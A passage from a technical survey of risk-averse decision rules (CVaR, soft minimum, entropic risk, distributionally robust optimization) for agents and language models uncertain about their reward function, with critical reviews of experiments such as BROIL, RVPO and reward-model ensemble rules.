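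The risk-neutral policy never replaced parts. With $\lambda=0$, the agent always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes replaced them in the two states before it. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ also led to random choices. Randomizing can help because the uncertain costs differ between states and actions, so a policy that spreads its choices is less exposed to any one cost. The researchers report that giving up a little expected return improved CVaR considerably.

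In the other problem, the agent saw a single demonstration in a grid of white and red cells whose rewards it did not know. The demonstrator stayed on white cells and headed for an exit. The demonstration included no actions in the top right corner, where the shortest way to the exit crossed red cells. The researchers drew 2,000 samples from the posterior, set $\alpha=0.95$, and compared BROIL with two established methods. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is risk-neutral and matches the demonstrator's average feature totals while keeping the agent's actions as random as possible. The maximin method, the linear program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire, maximizes the agent's performance relative to the demonstrator under the worst-case reward function.

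Maximum entropy produced a very random policy that sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. The maximin policy avoided red cells, but it did not always leave quickly because it was also designed to match the demonstrator's feature totals exactly. Both versions of BROIL did better than either method across the posterior.

The comparison favours BROIL because the researchers judged every policy by its returns over the same posterior that BROIL had optimized over. They did this to avoid committing to one true reward function. The comparison shows that the linear program achieves its objective, and that the two older methods optimize objectives that can lead to poor behaviour. It doesn't show how the policies would rank under an independently chosen true reward.

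Even the most cautious policy, with $\lambda=0$, took a shortcut through one red cell. White cells might be penalized too, and under the candidate reward functions that penalized them, a long walk around the red cells would score very badly. The agent avoided red cells only when the researchers scored it relative to the demonstrator, a version that a later section examines. Greater risk aversion therefore does not always make an agent avoid what is unfamiliar.

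### Training a neural network on the mixture

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, so it cannot be applied to a robot arm with continuous joint angles. Javed and colleagues adapted the objective to policy gradient methods, which run the current policy, estimate which actions did better than expected, and adjust the parameters of a neural network to make those actions more likely.

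In each round, the algorithm collects a set of runs and scores every run under every candidate reward function. The average score under candidate $i$ estimates the return $v_i$. This takes extra computation but no extra experience, which is usually harder to get.

The algorithm then finds the cutoff $\sigma^*$. The expression that defines CVaR consists of straight segments that meet at the returns $v_1,\dots,v_N$, so its maximum must occur at one of these returns. The algorithm can therefore try each $v_i$ as the cutoff and keep the one that gives the largest value.

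With the cutoff in hand, candidate $i$ gets the following weight in the update:

$$p_i\Big(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf 1_{v_i\le\sigma^*}\Big)$$

Every candidate gets a weight of $\lambda$ times its probability, and those in the tail get additional weight. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.3$, a candidate in the tail counts about 24 times as much as an equally probable one outside it. The update therefore mainly improves the policy under the reward functions where it currently does badly. As the policy improves there, other candidates may enter the tail and receive the additional weight instead.

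The printed weight can be much too large when there are few candidates, because it counts the candidate at the cutoff in full even if only part of its probability belongs in the tail. One test problem, balancing a pole on a cart, had seven equally probable candidates and $\alpha=0.95$. The tail contains about a third of the worst candidate's probability, so CVaR is that candidate's return. Its gradient should therefore have a weight of 1, but the formula gives $(1/7)/0.05\approx2.9$. If the code follows the formula, a nominal $\lambda$ of 0.5 acts like 0.26. With thousands of samples, the error would be negligible.

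Javed and colleagues first tested the algorithm with known probabilities for the candidates. In a navigation task, a robot could reach its goal directly through a gray region or go around it. Each step in the region adds an uncertain bonus $b$. (The printed reward formula subtracts $b$, but the accompanying text requires it to be a bonus.)

| Bonus b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
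| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The mean bonus is +5, so a risk-neutral robot goes straight through. The experiments used $\alpha=0.96$, and the worst 4% of the distribution lies entirely within the −500 outcome. If we ignore distance, a step in the region is therefore worth $5\lambda-500(1-\lambda)$, which is negative for any $\lambda$ below 0.99. Whether a more cautious robot still crosses depends on how much reward it would lose by taking the longer path. In the experiments, the robot cut straight through at high values of $\lambda$, partly avoided the region at 0.45, and went almost entirely around it at low values. Training became less reliable when $\lambda$ was close to zero, which a later section discusses.

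### Tests with few demonstrations

In three further tests, the agent had to infer its reward function from a few comparisons between recorded runs. Javed and colleagues tested their algorithm against five others. The most informative baseline maximizes the mean reward over the same kind of posterior, so it differs from theirs mainly in the decision rule. The others copy the demonstrated actions, train a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrations (with or without an aversion to bad runs), or optimize the single most likely reward function.

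TrashBot is a simulated robot that should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the gray area around it. The agent received three comparisons. Each candidate reward function was a weighted sum of three features: being in the white area, being in the gray area, and picking up trash. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the demonstrations, the arm never went near one region of the table, but in the tests this region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

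| Measure | Mean of the posterior | Best of the five other methods | Mixture with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces collected | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 8.4 ± 0.5 |
| TrashBot: steps in the gray area | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps in the unfamiliar region | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

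The spreads are standard deviations. The TrashBot results come from 10 training seeds and the Reacher results from 3, with 100 test runs each. The best result among the other methods can come from a different method in each row. For example, the method that spent 2.1 steps in the unfamiliar region spent an average of only 4.6 steps at the target.

The mixture's advantage is clearest in Reacher. The comparisons contained no information about the unfamiliar region, so the region's reward weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the posterior. The mean of the sampled weights happened to be positive, so the risk-neutral arm often entered the region. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.15$, the risk-averse arm mostly stayed out and spent about as much time at the target as the risk-neutral arm did. The limitation is the same as in the lava problem, since the arm would have avoided the region just as carefully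 if entering it had been good.

The TrashBot result is larger but harder to interpret. The mean reward function gave roughly equal positive weights to being in the white area and picking up trash, so the robot could earn a lot by wandering around the white area. Some candidate reward functions gave the white area a negative weight, and a policy that also had to do well under those needed to collect trash. Javed and colleagues attribute the improvement to this hedging. However, the trash lies inside the white area, so the best policy for the mean reward function would collect it too. The poor performance of the policy trained on the mean reward function suggests that training did not find the best policy, and part of the mixture's advantage probably came from giving the training algorithm a clearer signal.

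Caution had a small role in the TrashBot objective. The researchers used only 20 posterior samples and set $\alpha=0.95$, so the tail was one reward function. They report results for $\lambda=0.8$, the best value they tried, which gave the worst reward function six times the weight of each of the others.

The benefit in the gray area is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate comparison with the same amount of training, the mixture collected 9.2 ± 2.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 ± 5.9 steps in the gray area. With 82 times as much training, the adversarial imitation method spent 0.35 ± 1.8 steps there but still collected only 3.3 pieces.

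In the Atari game Boxing, the score is the number of hits the agent lands minus the number it receives. The agent learned from three comparisons of mediocre play, with features for landing a hit, getting hit and keeping away from the opponent. Both the mean and the most likely reward function put a high weight on landing hits and did not account for the danger of staying close. The mixture scored 23.9 ± 13.5 over three seeds, while the average scores of the five other methods ranged from −15.0 to 1.7. The reported result is again for the best $\lambda$, here 0.3. Choosing $\lambda$ by its test result biases the comparison somewhat in the mixture's favour, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

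### When the tail includes bad luck

Other methods use CVaR with learned rewards but average over a different tail. The risk-averse imitation method in the comparison above considers the worst runs under a single learned reward function, so it guards against randomness in the environment. On TrashBot it collected only 1.1 ± 1.2 pieces of trash, which Javed and colleagues attribute to its ignoring uncertainty about the reward function. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik mix the mean with CVaR when the transition probabilities are uncertain, which is also epistemic uncertainty, but about how the environment works.

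*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) combines uncertainty about rewards with randomness. It starts from a fixed set of human comparisons in which some runs appear much more often than others. A run that won three of four comparisons and one that won 75 of 100 have the same success rate, but we know much less about the first. The method represents each run's chance of beating an average run with a beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of wins and losses. With a flat prior, the standard deviation of this chance is 0.18 for the run with four comparisons and 0.04 for the run with 100.

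These distributions help train a reward model that predicts the mean and spread of the reward at every step. The agent then learns the distribution of total reward that can follow each action, and chooses actions to maximize the average over the worst part of that distribution. It also keeps a running threshold that tracks the reward collected so far, which prevents it from changing its plan halfway, as the robot did.

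The resulting distribution combines the spread of the predicted rewards with the randomness of the environment, so the agent treats both as the same kind of risk. The method also samples a separate reward for every step. If the reward at each of 100 steps has a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 10 when the errors are independent, but 100 when the same mistake about what people want affects every step. Sampling step by step therefore understates the risk of a systematically wrong objective, whereas averaging over whole candidate reward functions accounts for errors shared across steps.

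Most of the experiments tested protection against chance. Xu and colleagues added noise to the agent's movements inside certain regions of three mazes and two robot tasks, then measured how long the agent stayed there and how much reward it collected in its worst 10% of runs. They used four seeds and 100 test runs for each. In the three mazes, their agent spent an average of 86, 5 and 28 steps in the noisy regions, compared with 172, 98 and 54 for an agent that used five reward models and a risk-averse objective. The rewards in the worst runs were less conclusive. In the first maze, their agent averaged −16.6 ± 58.9, compared with −30.3 ± 44.6 for the next best.

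Comparing the method with a version that maximized the mean instead of CVaR isolates the effect of the decision rule. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, switching from the mean to CVaR reduced the time in the noisy region from 53 steps to 22. The average reward over the worst runs improved from −2,635 to −2,215, while the average over all runs fell from −1,768 to −1,896. CVaR should produce this trade of some average performance for better results in the worst runs. However, the simulated comparisons that trained the reward model already took time in the noisy regions into account, so the agent did not have to discover this danger through its own uncertainty.

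Xu and colleagues' experiment with language models comes closer to testing uncertainty about the objective, because the environment adds no randomness when a model generates text. They trained two models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on comparisons that put safety first, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers to 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm. The new method produced fewer harmful answers than ordinary training from human feedback. They attribute this to high uncertainty about harmful sentences that are rare in the data. They also compared the method with the distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which did fairly well on safety. Both comparisons changed the reward model and the decision rule together, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from CVaR.

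## The soft minimum and entropic rules

Conditional value at risk gives extra weight to candidate reward functions below a cutoff and none to those just above it. The soft minimum has no cutoff. It gives a candidate more weight the worse the policy does under it:

$$S_\tau(\pi)=-\tau\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{-\rho(\pi,R_i)/\tau}$$

The exponential is largest for the lowest returns, so they count most in the sum. The logarithm converts the result back into the units of the return. The temperature $\tau$ has the same units and sets how strongly low returns dominate. In finance, the negative of this score is called the entropic risk measure. Many papers use the inverse of $\tau$, written $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $k$, for which a larger value means more caution.

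| Route | τ = 1000 | τ = 100 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 4.9 | 3.7 | −17.6 |
| Middle route | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The robot in the yard takes the detour at temperatures below about 12, the middle route between about 12 and 182, and the shortcut above about 182.

### From the mean to the minimum

At a high temperature every exponent is close to zero, where $e^{-x}\approx 1-x$ and $\log(1-y)\approx -y$. The score is then approximately the mean return. To see what happens at a low temperature, let $m$ be the lowest return and factor it out of the sum:

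$$S_\tau(\pi)=m-\tau\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{-(\rho_i-m)/\tau}$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, every term vanishes except those with $\rho_i=m$. The logarithm then approaches a constant, so its product with $\tau$ approaches zero and the score approaches the minimum, $m$.

Between these limits, the score has an expansion in powers of $1/\tau$:

$$S_\tau(\pi)=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\tau^2}-\cdots$$

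Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the returns across the posterior, and $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the unusual outcomes are mostly losses. At $\tau=100$, the mean and variance give the shortcut a score of 3.88. The third term lowers this to 3.73, close to the exact value of 3.71. At $\tau=10$, the mean and variance alone give −6.25, far from the exact value of −17.6. The expansion is useful only when the returns vary little compared with the temperature.

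No term in the sum is negative, so each candidate sets a ceiling on the score:

$$S_\tau(\pi)\le \rho_i+\tau\log\frac{1}{p_i}$$

At $\tau=10$, the flower-bed candidate limits the shortcut's soft minimum to at most $-40+23=-17$. The robot would therefore take the detour even if the shortcut returned a million under the other nine candidates, which is the fault Armstrong found in the minimum. At $\tau=100$, the limit rises to 190, and the robot would take the shortcut if it returned a million under those nine.

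Unlike the minimum, the soft minimum weights each candidate by its probability. If the flower-bed candidate had a probability of one in a million, its 50-point penalty would barely change the shortcut's score at $\tau=10$, but a 200-point penalty would lower the score from 10 to −52. An improbable candidate's influence grows exponentially with the loss, so at low temperatures the choice can depend on extreme losses from the prior that no demonstration has tested.

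*Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) describes entropic risk as the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility function. Here, the score is the guaranteed return that an agent with utility $-e^{-\rho/\tau}$ would find exactly as good as the uncertain one. Adding 5 points to every return adds 5 points to the score and changes no decisions.

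Doubling every return can change a decision, because $S_\tau(2\rho)=2S_{\tau/2}(\rho)$. At $\tau=15$ the robot takes the middle route, but if a designer doubles all the rewards and keeps $\tau$ fixed, it takes the detour. The soft minimum therefore lacks positive homogeneity and is not coherent, unlike CVaR, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. It still favors hedging, since two shortcuts that are bad under different candidates each score 3.7 at $\tau=100$, while a coin toss between them scores 4.5.

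### Training without a cutoff

When a policy changes slightly, the soft minimum responds to the change in return under candidate $i$ with the weight

$$w_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{-\rho_i/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-\rho_j/\tau}}$$

The flower-bed candidate has a probability of 10%, but for the shortcut its weight is 15% at $\tau=100$ and 94% at $\tau=10$. These weights change gradually as a candidate's return changes, whereas CVaR's jump when the return crosses the cutoff.

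This smoothness seemed like a way to fix the unstable training that Javed and colleagues had seen when they put almost all the weight on CVaR. In the navigation task, the policy trained on CVaR alone did worse on both expected return and CVaR than one trained with $\lambda=0.2$. They suspected that the jump at the cutoff caused the instability, so they repeated three experiments with the soft minimum in place of CVaR.

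The results were much the same. The only clear difference was in the navigation task, where at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=0.2$ the robot cut through the edge of the uncertain region, which it had avoided entirely under CVaR. The trash-collecting robot did best with $\lambda=0.7$ instead of 0.8. On the pole-balancing task, the two versions were about equally stable, so the jump in the weights was probably not the main cause of the instability. Any rule that concentrates on a few bad candidates gives the agent less information to learn from, even if the weights change smoothly.

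Eriksson and Dimitrakakis had trained policies on the same objective two years earlier, with both rewards and transition probabilities uncertain. In a grid world, their risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral one. In an option-pricing task, the agent was too cautious at a temperature of 1000 but behaved much like an ordinary agent at 100 and 10. According to the formula, caution should decrease as the temperature rises, so noise in training may have mattered more than the temperature. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis list high variance among the method's weaknesses.

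A related approach maximizes the mean return and uses the soft minimum only as a safety requirement. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020), in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, require it to stay above a chosen level $b$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\rho]\quad\text{subject to}\quad S_\tau(\pi)\ge b$$

Their uncertainty concerns the transition probabilities, with a posterior over models of the environment. The algorithm samples several models, simulates the policy in each, and adjusts the weight on the constraint along with the policy. (The printed penalty has the wrong sign, which would reward the agent for breaking the constraint.)

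In the simplest test, an agent chose among three assets with $b=1$ and a temperature of about 1.1. The first two had normally distributed returns, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 4 and standard deviation 6. The third had Pareto-distributed returns with a mean of 3 and a minimum of 1. The risk-neutral agent settled on the second asset, whose soft minimum is about −12. The constrained agent settled on the third, the only one that meets the requirement by itself.

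A rule that penalized variance would have rejected the third asset, because its Pareto distribution has infinite variance. All of that variance comes from very large gains, which do no harm. The size of these gains barely affects the soft minimum, because $e^{-\rho/\tau}$ is close to zero for all of them.

Russel and colleagues also tested pole balancing with no randomness in the environment, so all the risk came from uncertainty about the model. Their method kept the average return close to the risk-neutral agent's and cut the variance by more than half. A method that guarded against random outcomes had as much variance as the risk-neutral agent. In an inventory problem with both kinds of uncertainty, their method had only a slight advantage. These results support matching the rule to the kind of uncertainty present, although none of the experiments involved an unknown reward function.

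### Replanning halfway through a task

A CVaR agent that replans halfway may abandon its original plan because it ignores what it has already lost. The soft minimum offers a convenient way to keep track of this. If $h_i$ is the return so far under candidate $i$ and $f_i$ is the return still to come, the score is

$$-\tau\log\sum_i \big(p_i\,e^{-h_i/\tau}\big)\,e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

The agent can therefore multiply each probability by $e^{-h_i/\tau}$, rescale, and plan the rest of the task with the new weights. In the earlier example, the first half of the journey lost 10 points under candidate A and nothing under candidate B. At $\tau=5$, the weight on A rises from 50% to 88%, and the robot keeps to its original plan.

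Russel and colleagues chose entropic risk partly because it is time-consistent, and they conclude that their policy does not need to depend on history. This holds when the agent knows how much reward it has collected, because past reward then contributes the same factor to every term, and the factor cancels. An agent with an unknown reward function does not know how much it has collected, so if it drops the adjusted weights, it can change its plan as a CVaR agent does.

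### An adversary who pays to change the odds

The exponential also follows from a simple game, so it is less arbitrary than it may look. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to explain how developers combine the scores of several reward models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a language model against learned rewards.

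An adversary replaces the posterior $p$ with another distribution $q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible. Changing the odds has a cost, equal to $\tau$ times the KL divergence between the two distributions:

$$\min_q\ \Big(\sum_i q_i\,r_i+\tau\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\Big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward under candidate $i$. Let $q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p_i e^{-r_i/\tau}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that, for every $q$, the expression in brackets equals

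$$-\tau\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{-r_i/\tau}\;+\;\tau\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{q_i^*}$$

The first term is the soft minimum and does not depend on $q$. The second is $\tau$ times a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $q=q^*$. The adversary's best choice is therefore $q^*$, the same weights that appear in the gradient, and the resulting value is the soft minimum.

In the yard at $\tau=10$, when the robot plans to take the shortcut, the adversary raises the probability of the flower bed from 10% to 94%. This lowers the expected return to −37.1, and the adversary's penalty adds 19.6, for a total of −17.6. When the robot plans to take the middle route, the adversary has less to gain and raises the probability only to 35%. Other limits on the adversary lead to other rules, which the next section covers.

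Hahami and colleagues use the game to relate three rules for ensembles of reward models that Coste and colleagues had proposed earlier as separate heuristics:

| Rule | Score for a response | Relation to the soft minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the models' scores | Limit as τ grows |
| Worst case | Lowest score | Limit as τ falls to zero |
| Variance penalty | Average minus $c$ times the variance | First two terms of the expansion, with $c=1/(2\tau)$ |

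The variance penalty is exact when the scores are normally distributed, because all the later terms of the expansion are then zero. Hahami and colleagues set $\tau$ equal to the coefficient that keeps the language model near its starting point. Their paper contains derivations and an illustration but no training experiments. Later sections discuss this choice of $\tau$ and the tests of these ensemble rules.

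### When the variance penalty goes too far

In Hahami and colleagues' example, eight of ten reward models give a response a high score and two give it a low one. As the temperature falls, the soft minimum approaches the lowest score, but the variance penalty keeps growing and eventually pushes the response's overall score below all ten models' scores. No reweighting of the models could produce a score that low, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest score in it.

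In the yard example at $\tau=1$, the shortcut has a variance-penalized score of $5-225/2=-107.5$, far below its return of −40 under the worst candidate. The score has no lower limit as $\tau$ approaches zero, because the variance penalty grows in proportion to $1/\tau$.

The variance term also penalizes unusually high returns. Suppose a fourth route returned 3 under nine candidates and 103 under the tenth, making it at least as good as the detour under every candidate. At $\tau=10$, its mean is 13 and its variance is 900, so the variance penalty gives it a score of −32 and ranks it below the detour. The soft minimum gives it 4.1 and ranks it above the detour.

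Scoring each response separately adds further caution, whichever form of the penalty the developer uses. Suppose two equally probable reward models score two responses. One gives them 10 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 10. At $\tau=1$, each response has a soft minimum of 0.7. A language model that produces each response half the time has an expected reward of 5 under both reward models, so the soft minimum of its expected reward is 5. Separate scoring misses the benefit of this hedge because it combines low scores from different reward models, just as the per-step minimum in Lavaland combined penalties from different samples. Its advantage is that it gives each response a single number, which standard training methods can use directly.

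### Too few samples make the score too high

When the agent estimates the soft minimum from sampled candidates, its estimate is too high on average. The sample mean of $e^{-\rho/\tau}$ is correct on average, but the logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of the sample mean is on average lower than the logarithm of the true mean. Multiplying by $-\tau$ turns this underestimate into an overestimate.

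The yard example shows why. Five independent samples miss the flower-bed candidate 59% of the time, and the shortcut then scores 10. Averaged over all possible samples of five, the estimate at $\tau=10$ is −4.6, compared with the true score of −17.6.

Sadana and colleagues show that large samples may not be enough either. In their example, an insurer sets the lowest premium it can accept for a random loss that averages 2.4. With a temperature of 0.5, the most cautious setting they tried, the correct premium is 3.27. They simulated the estimate 10,000 times for each sample size and found that the more risk-averse insurers still charged significantly too little with 500 samples. In this case, the standard deviation of the exponential of the loss is about 14,000 times its mean, so the estimate depends on extreme losses that a sample of 500 rarely contains.

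A standard remedy is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing ones to measure how far an estimate tends to be off. The bootstrap still underestimates the risk here, because the existing samples lack the extreme cases. Sadana and colleagues instead fit a smooth distribution with a component for the tail, draw new samples from it, and use them to estimate and correct the bias. The accuracy of this correction depends on how well the tail is fitted. Choosing a policy with the same samples adds a second optimistic error, as it does for CVaR.

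For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default. They argue that three to ten models are too few to estimate the later terms of the expansion, and that even the variance has a typical error of about 71% with five models. But dropping the later terms introduces an error of its own. In the yard at $\tau=10$, the variance penalty averages −6.25 over repeated samples, which is hardly closer to −17.6 than the direct estimate. The penalty works well when the models' scores are roughly symmetric around their mean, but less well when one model gives a rare, very low score, which is when a developer would most want protection.

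### The version that rewards uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues also derive a score with the opposite attitude to uncertainty:

$$\tau\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{r_i/\tau}\;\approx\;\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}$$

Reinforcement learning can be viewed as inference. The developer imagines an event, "this response is optimal", whose probability is proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, and trains the language model to produce responses in proportion to how probable they are given that event. When the reward is uncertain, Bayes' rule averages $e^{r/\tau}$ over the candidate reward functions. High rewards dominate this average, so even a small chance of being excellent raises a response's score. At $\tau=10$, the shortcut scores 9.0, well above its mean reward of 5.

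The adversary in the other derivation in effect becomes an ally, which shifts probability toward high rewards but incurs a penalty for doing so. Both scores use the same posterior, and for symmetric distributions they lie equally far from the mean on opposite sides.

Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic score Bayes-optimal under this assumption about the imagined event, but Bayesian reasoning alone does not require optimism. The usual training objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior replaces the reward with its mean and adds no bonus for uncertainty. The optimism comes from averaging the exponentials. It favors responses on which the reward models disagree, so a developer worried about flaws in those models has good reason to avoid it.

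### Balancing several known objectives

The same formula can combine other lists of numbers. *TAP* (2026) applies it to the rewards of several attempts at the same task, so that training concentrates on the worst attempts. In that setting, the reward function is known and the risk comes from variation between attempts. Other researchers use soft minima to combine several objectives that all matter at once.

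Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, wanted an agent that avoids serious failures on any objective but still responds to large gains. An earlier method called MORE adds up $-e^{-x}$ over the objectives, where $x$ is the agent's value on each. This ranks options exactly as a soft minimum with equal weights and $\tau=1$ does. It has an upper limit, so once an objective is doing well, further gains hardly count. Their own method, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), changes the function for positive values:

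$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & \text{if } x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The logarithm grows slowly but without limit. In one test, an agent needed food and water and could also collect gold. When gold was worth 16 times as much as food, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 time steps collecting it, compared with 40 for the MORE agent, and ended up with slightly less food and water. The MORE agent spent less time on gold once gold's value passed a certain point, because it soon had enough to bring its function close to its upper limit.

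Smith and colleagues also compared SFELLA with a method that first brings a safety objective up to a threshold and only then considers the main task. They used four small grid worlds with a main objective and a safety objective. A separate performance measure, which the agents never saw, counted lasting damage such as broken bottles. The table gives average performance over 5,000 episodes of learning, with 100 repetitions:

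| Task | Plain sum | Safety threshold | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying breakable bottles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Carrying unbreakable bottles | 28.8 | 27.1 | 28.0 |
| Closing doors behind the agent | −0.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Moving a box (Sokoban) | −15.0 | 10.8 | −10.3 |

SFELLA did better than the threshold method during learning in three of the tasks. An agent with a threshold can stall early on because finishing the task seems unacceptably risky. After learning, the two methods performed almost identically in those three tasks.

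In Sokoban, the agent can either push a box quickly into a corner, where it stays for good, or take longer and leave it where it can be moved back. SFELLA scored only 4.4 on this task even after learning, compared with 40 for the threshold method. When the researchers multiplied the safety objective by ten, SFELLA also reached 40, so the failure came from the scale of the safety signal. Any rule built on a fixed exponential is sensitive to that scale.

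### A soft minimum over grading criteria

In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) apply the idea to language models graded on several criteria at once. In their main experiment, another language model judged each answer to a medical question on 5 to 17 criteria. If training averages these judgments, an answer that leaves out essential information can make up for it by being clear and friendly.

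Their method generates 16 answers to each question. It rescales the scores on each criterion to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the answers, then combines each answer's rescaled scores with a soft minimum. They lowered the temperature from 2 to 0.5 during training, which gradually gave more weight to each answer's lowest scores.

They compared this with three other ways of combining the standardized scores, which correspond to the three ensemble rules. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions, averaged over five training runs. Each cell shows the best score a run reached, then its final score.

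| Model size | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.180 / 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.214 / 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.207 / 0.042 | 0.243 / 0.157 | 0.222 / 0.153 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

The soft minimum was the only rule at or near the top for every model size. Its main benefit was that models lost less performance late in training. Its advantage in the best scores is smaller than it appears from the comparison with the mean. At 14 billion parameters, a simpler method, in which the judge gave each answer one overall grade, reached 0.242, and the standard deviations across runs were between 0.01 and 0.02.

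The temperature was also hard to choose. Montero and colleagues tried eleven temperature settings on the 7-billion-parameter model, with one training run each, and judged them on the same benchmark. The schedule they chose finished at 0.204 in that run but averaged 0.152 over five runs. Another schedule, which differed only in starting at a temperature of 1 instead of 2, finished at zero.

In a second experiment, two models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The soft minimum improved formatting sooner than the mean did, but final accuracy was about the same. The smaller model reached 71.9% with either rule, and the larger one reached 80.4% with the soft minimum and 80.7% with the mean.

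### Why one unknown objective is a different problem

Weights on known objectives express importance, while weights on candidate reward functions express probability. For example, an answer to a medical question should be both accurate and complete, and if it leaves out something essential, it has certainly failed to be complete. In the yard, the robot doesn't know whether the soil is a flower bed, and once it finds out, some of its candidate reward functions no longer matter.

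The robot can ask its owner about the soil and then stop hedging, but completeness will still matter whatever a doctor says. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could instead treat conflicts between human values as uncertainty about what people prefer, and ask them when that uncertainty is large. They leave open whether this would remove the need to model competing values explicitly.

The justification also differs, because a soft minimum over known objectives reflects the value judgment that success on one objective cannot fully make up for a severe failure on another. That judgment belongs inside a reward function, and an agent can hold it while maximizing the average over candidates, as Armstrong's agent did. A soft minimum over candidates reflects caution about not knowing which one is true. If the candidates already include a soft minimum over objectives, applying another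 over the candidates may count the same concern twice.

Standardization helps with known criteria, but it can defeat the purpose of hedging. Suppose the robot standardized the three routes' returns under each candidate reward function before applying a soft minimum with a temperature of 1. It would take the shortcut whether the penalty for crossing the flower bed was 50 points or 50 million, because standardizing removes information about how much is at stake.

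The properties that depend only on the formula carry over, including the smooth weights, the sensitivity to scale and the response to a faulty input. Montero and colleagues tested a faulty input by replacing the judgments on one criterion with random ones. Under the minimum, that criterion's influence rose to 2.1 times an equal share, because random scores are often the lowest. Under the soft minimum, it rose to only 1.2 times. Taking the minimum over an ensemble with one unreliable reward model has the same weakness, and a moderate temperature should also limit the damage there. The HealthBench gains are not evidence about hedging, because every criterion in that experiment counted and none could turn out to be the wrong objective.

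## Guarding against a wrong posterior: distributionally robust optimization

The soft minimum is the value of a game in which an adversary can change the posterior but incurs a penalty for doing so. Distributionally robust optimization motivates such an adversary by treating the posterior as an estimate that may be wrong. An agent that doubts the exact probabilities can look for a policy that does well under every distribution close to the posterior.

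These distributions form the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$, and the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \sum_i q_i\,\rho(\pi,R_i)$$

This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Their axioms do not determine the set of distributions, which can range from the posterior alone, which gives the mean, to every distribution over the candidate reward functions, which gives the minimum.

### Familiar rules as limits on an adversary

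Suppose the adversary can raise a candidate's probability to at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its posterior probability:

$$0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{1-\alpha},\qquad \sum_i q_i=1$$

The lowest expected return that the adversary can then produce is the policy's CVaR. Moving probability from a candidate under which the policy does better to one under which it does worse lowers the expected return, so the adversary fills the worst candidates to their caps, one after another, until the probabilities sum to one. Each filled candidate's probability has been multiplied by $1/(1-\alpha)$, so together these candidates make up a share $1-\alpha$ of the original posterior, counting the last candidate in part if necessary. The expected return is therefore the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the posterior.

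In the yard example, with a tail fraction of 50%, the adversary can double the flower bed's probability to 20%. The shortcut's expected score is then $0.2\times(-40)+0.8\times10=0$, which is its CVaR at that tail fraction.

Another possibility is that most of the posterior is right but a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability could belong anywhere on the list. The adversary puts that share on the worst candidate, so the policy scores

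$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\text{mean}+\varepsilon\cdot\text{minimum}$$

The mixture of mean and CVaR that Brown and colleagues use in BROIL combines the two limits. The adversary must leave a share $\lambda$ of the posterior as it is and can redistribute the rest under the CVaR cap. The ratio $q_i/p_i$ therefore lies between

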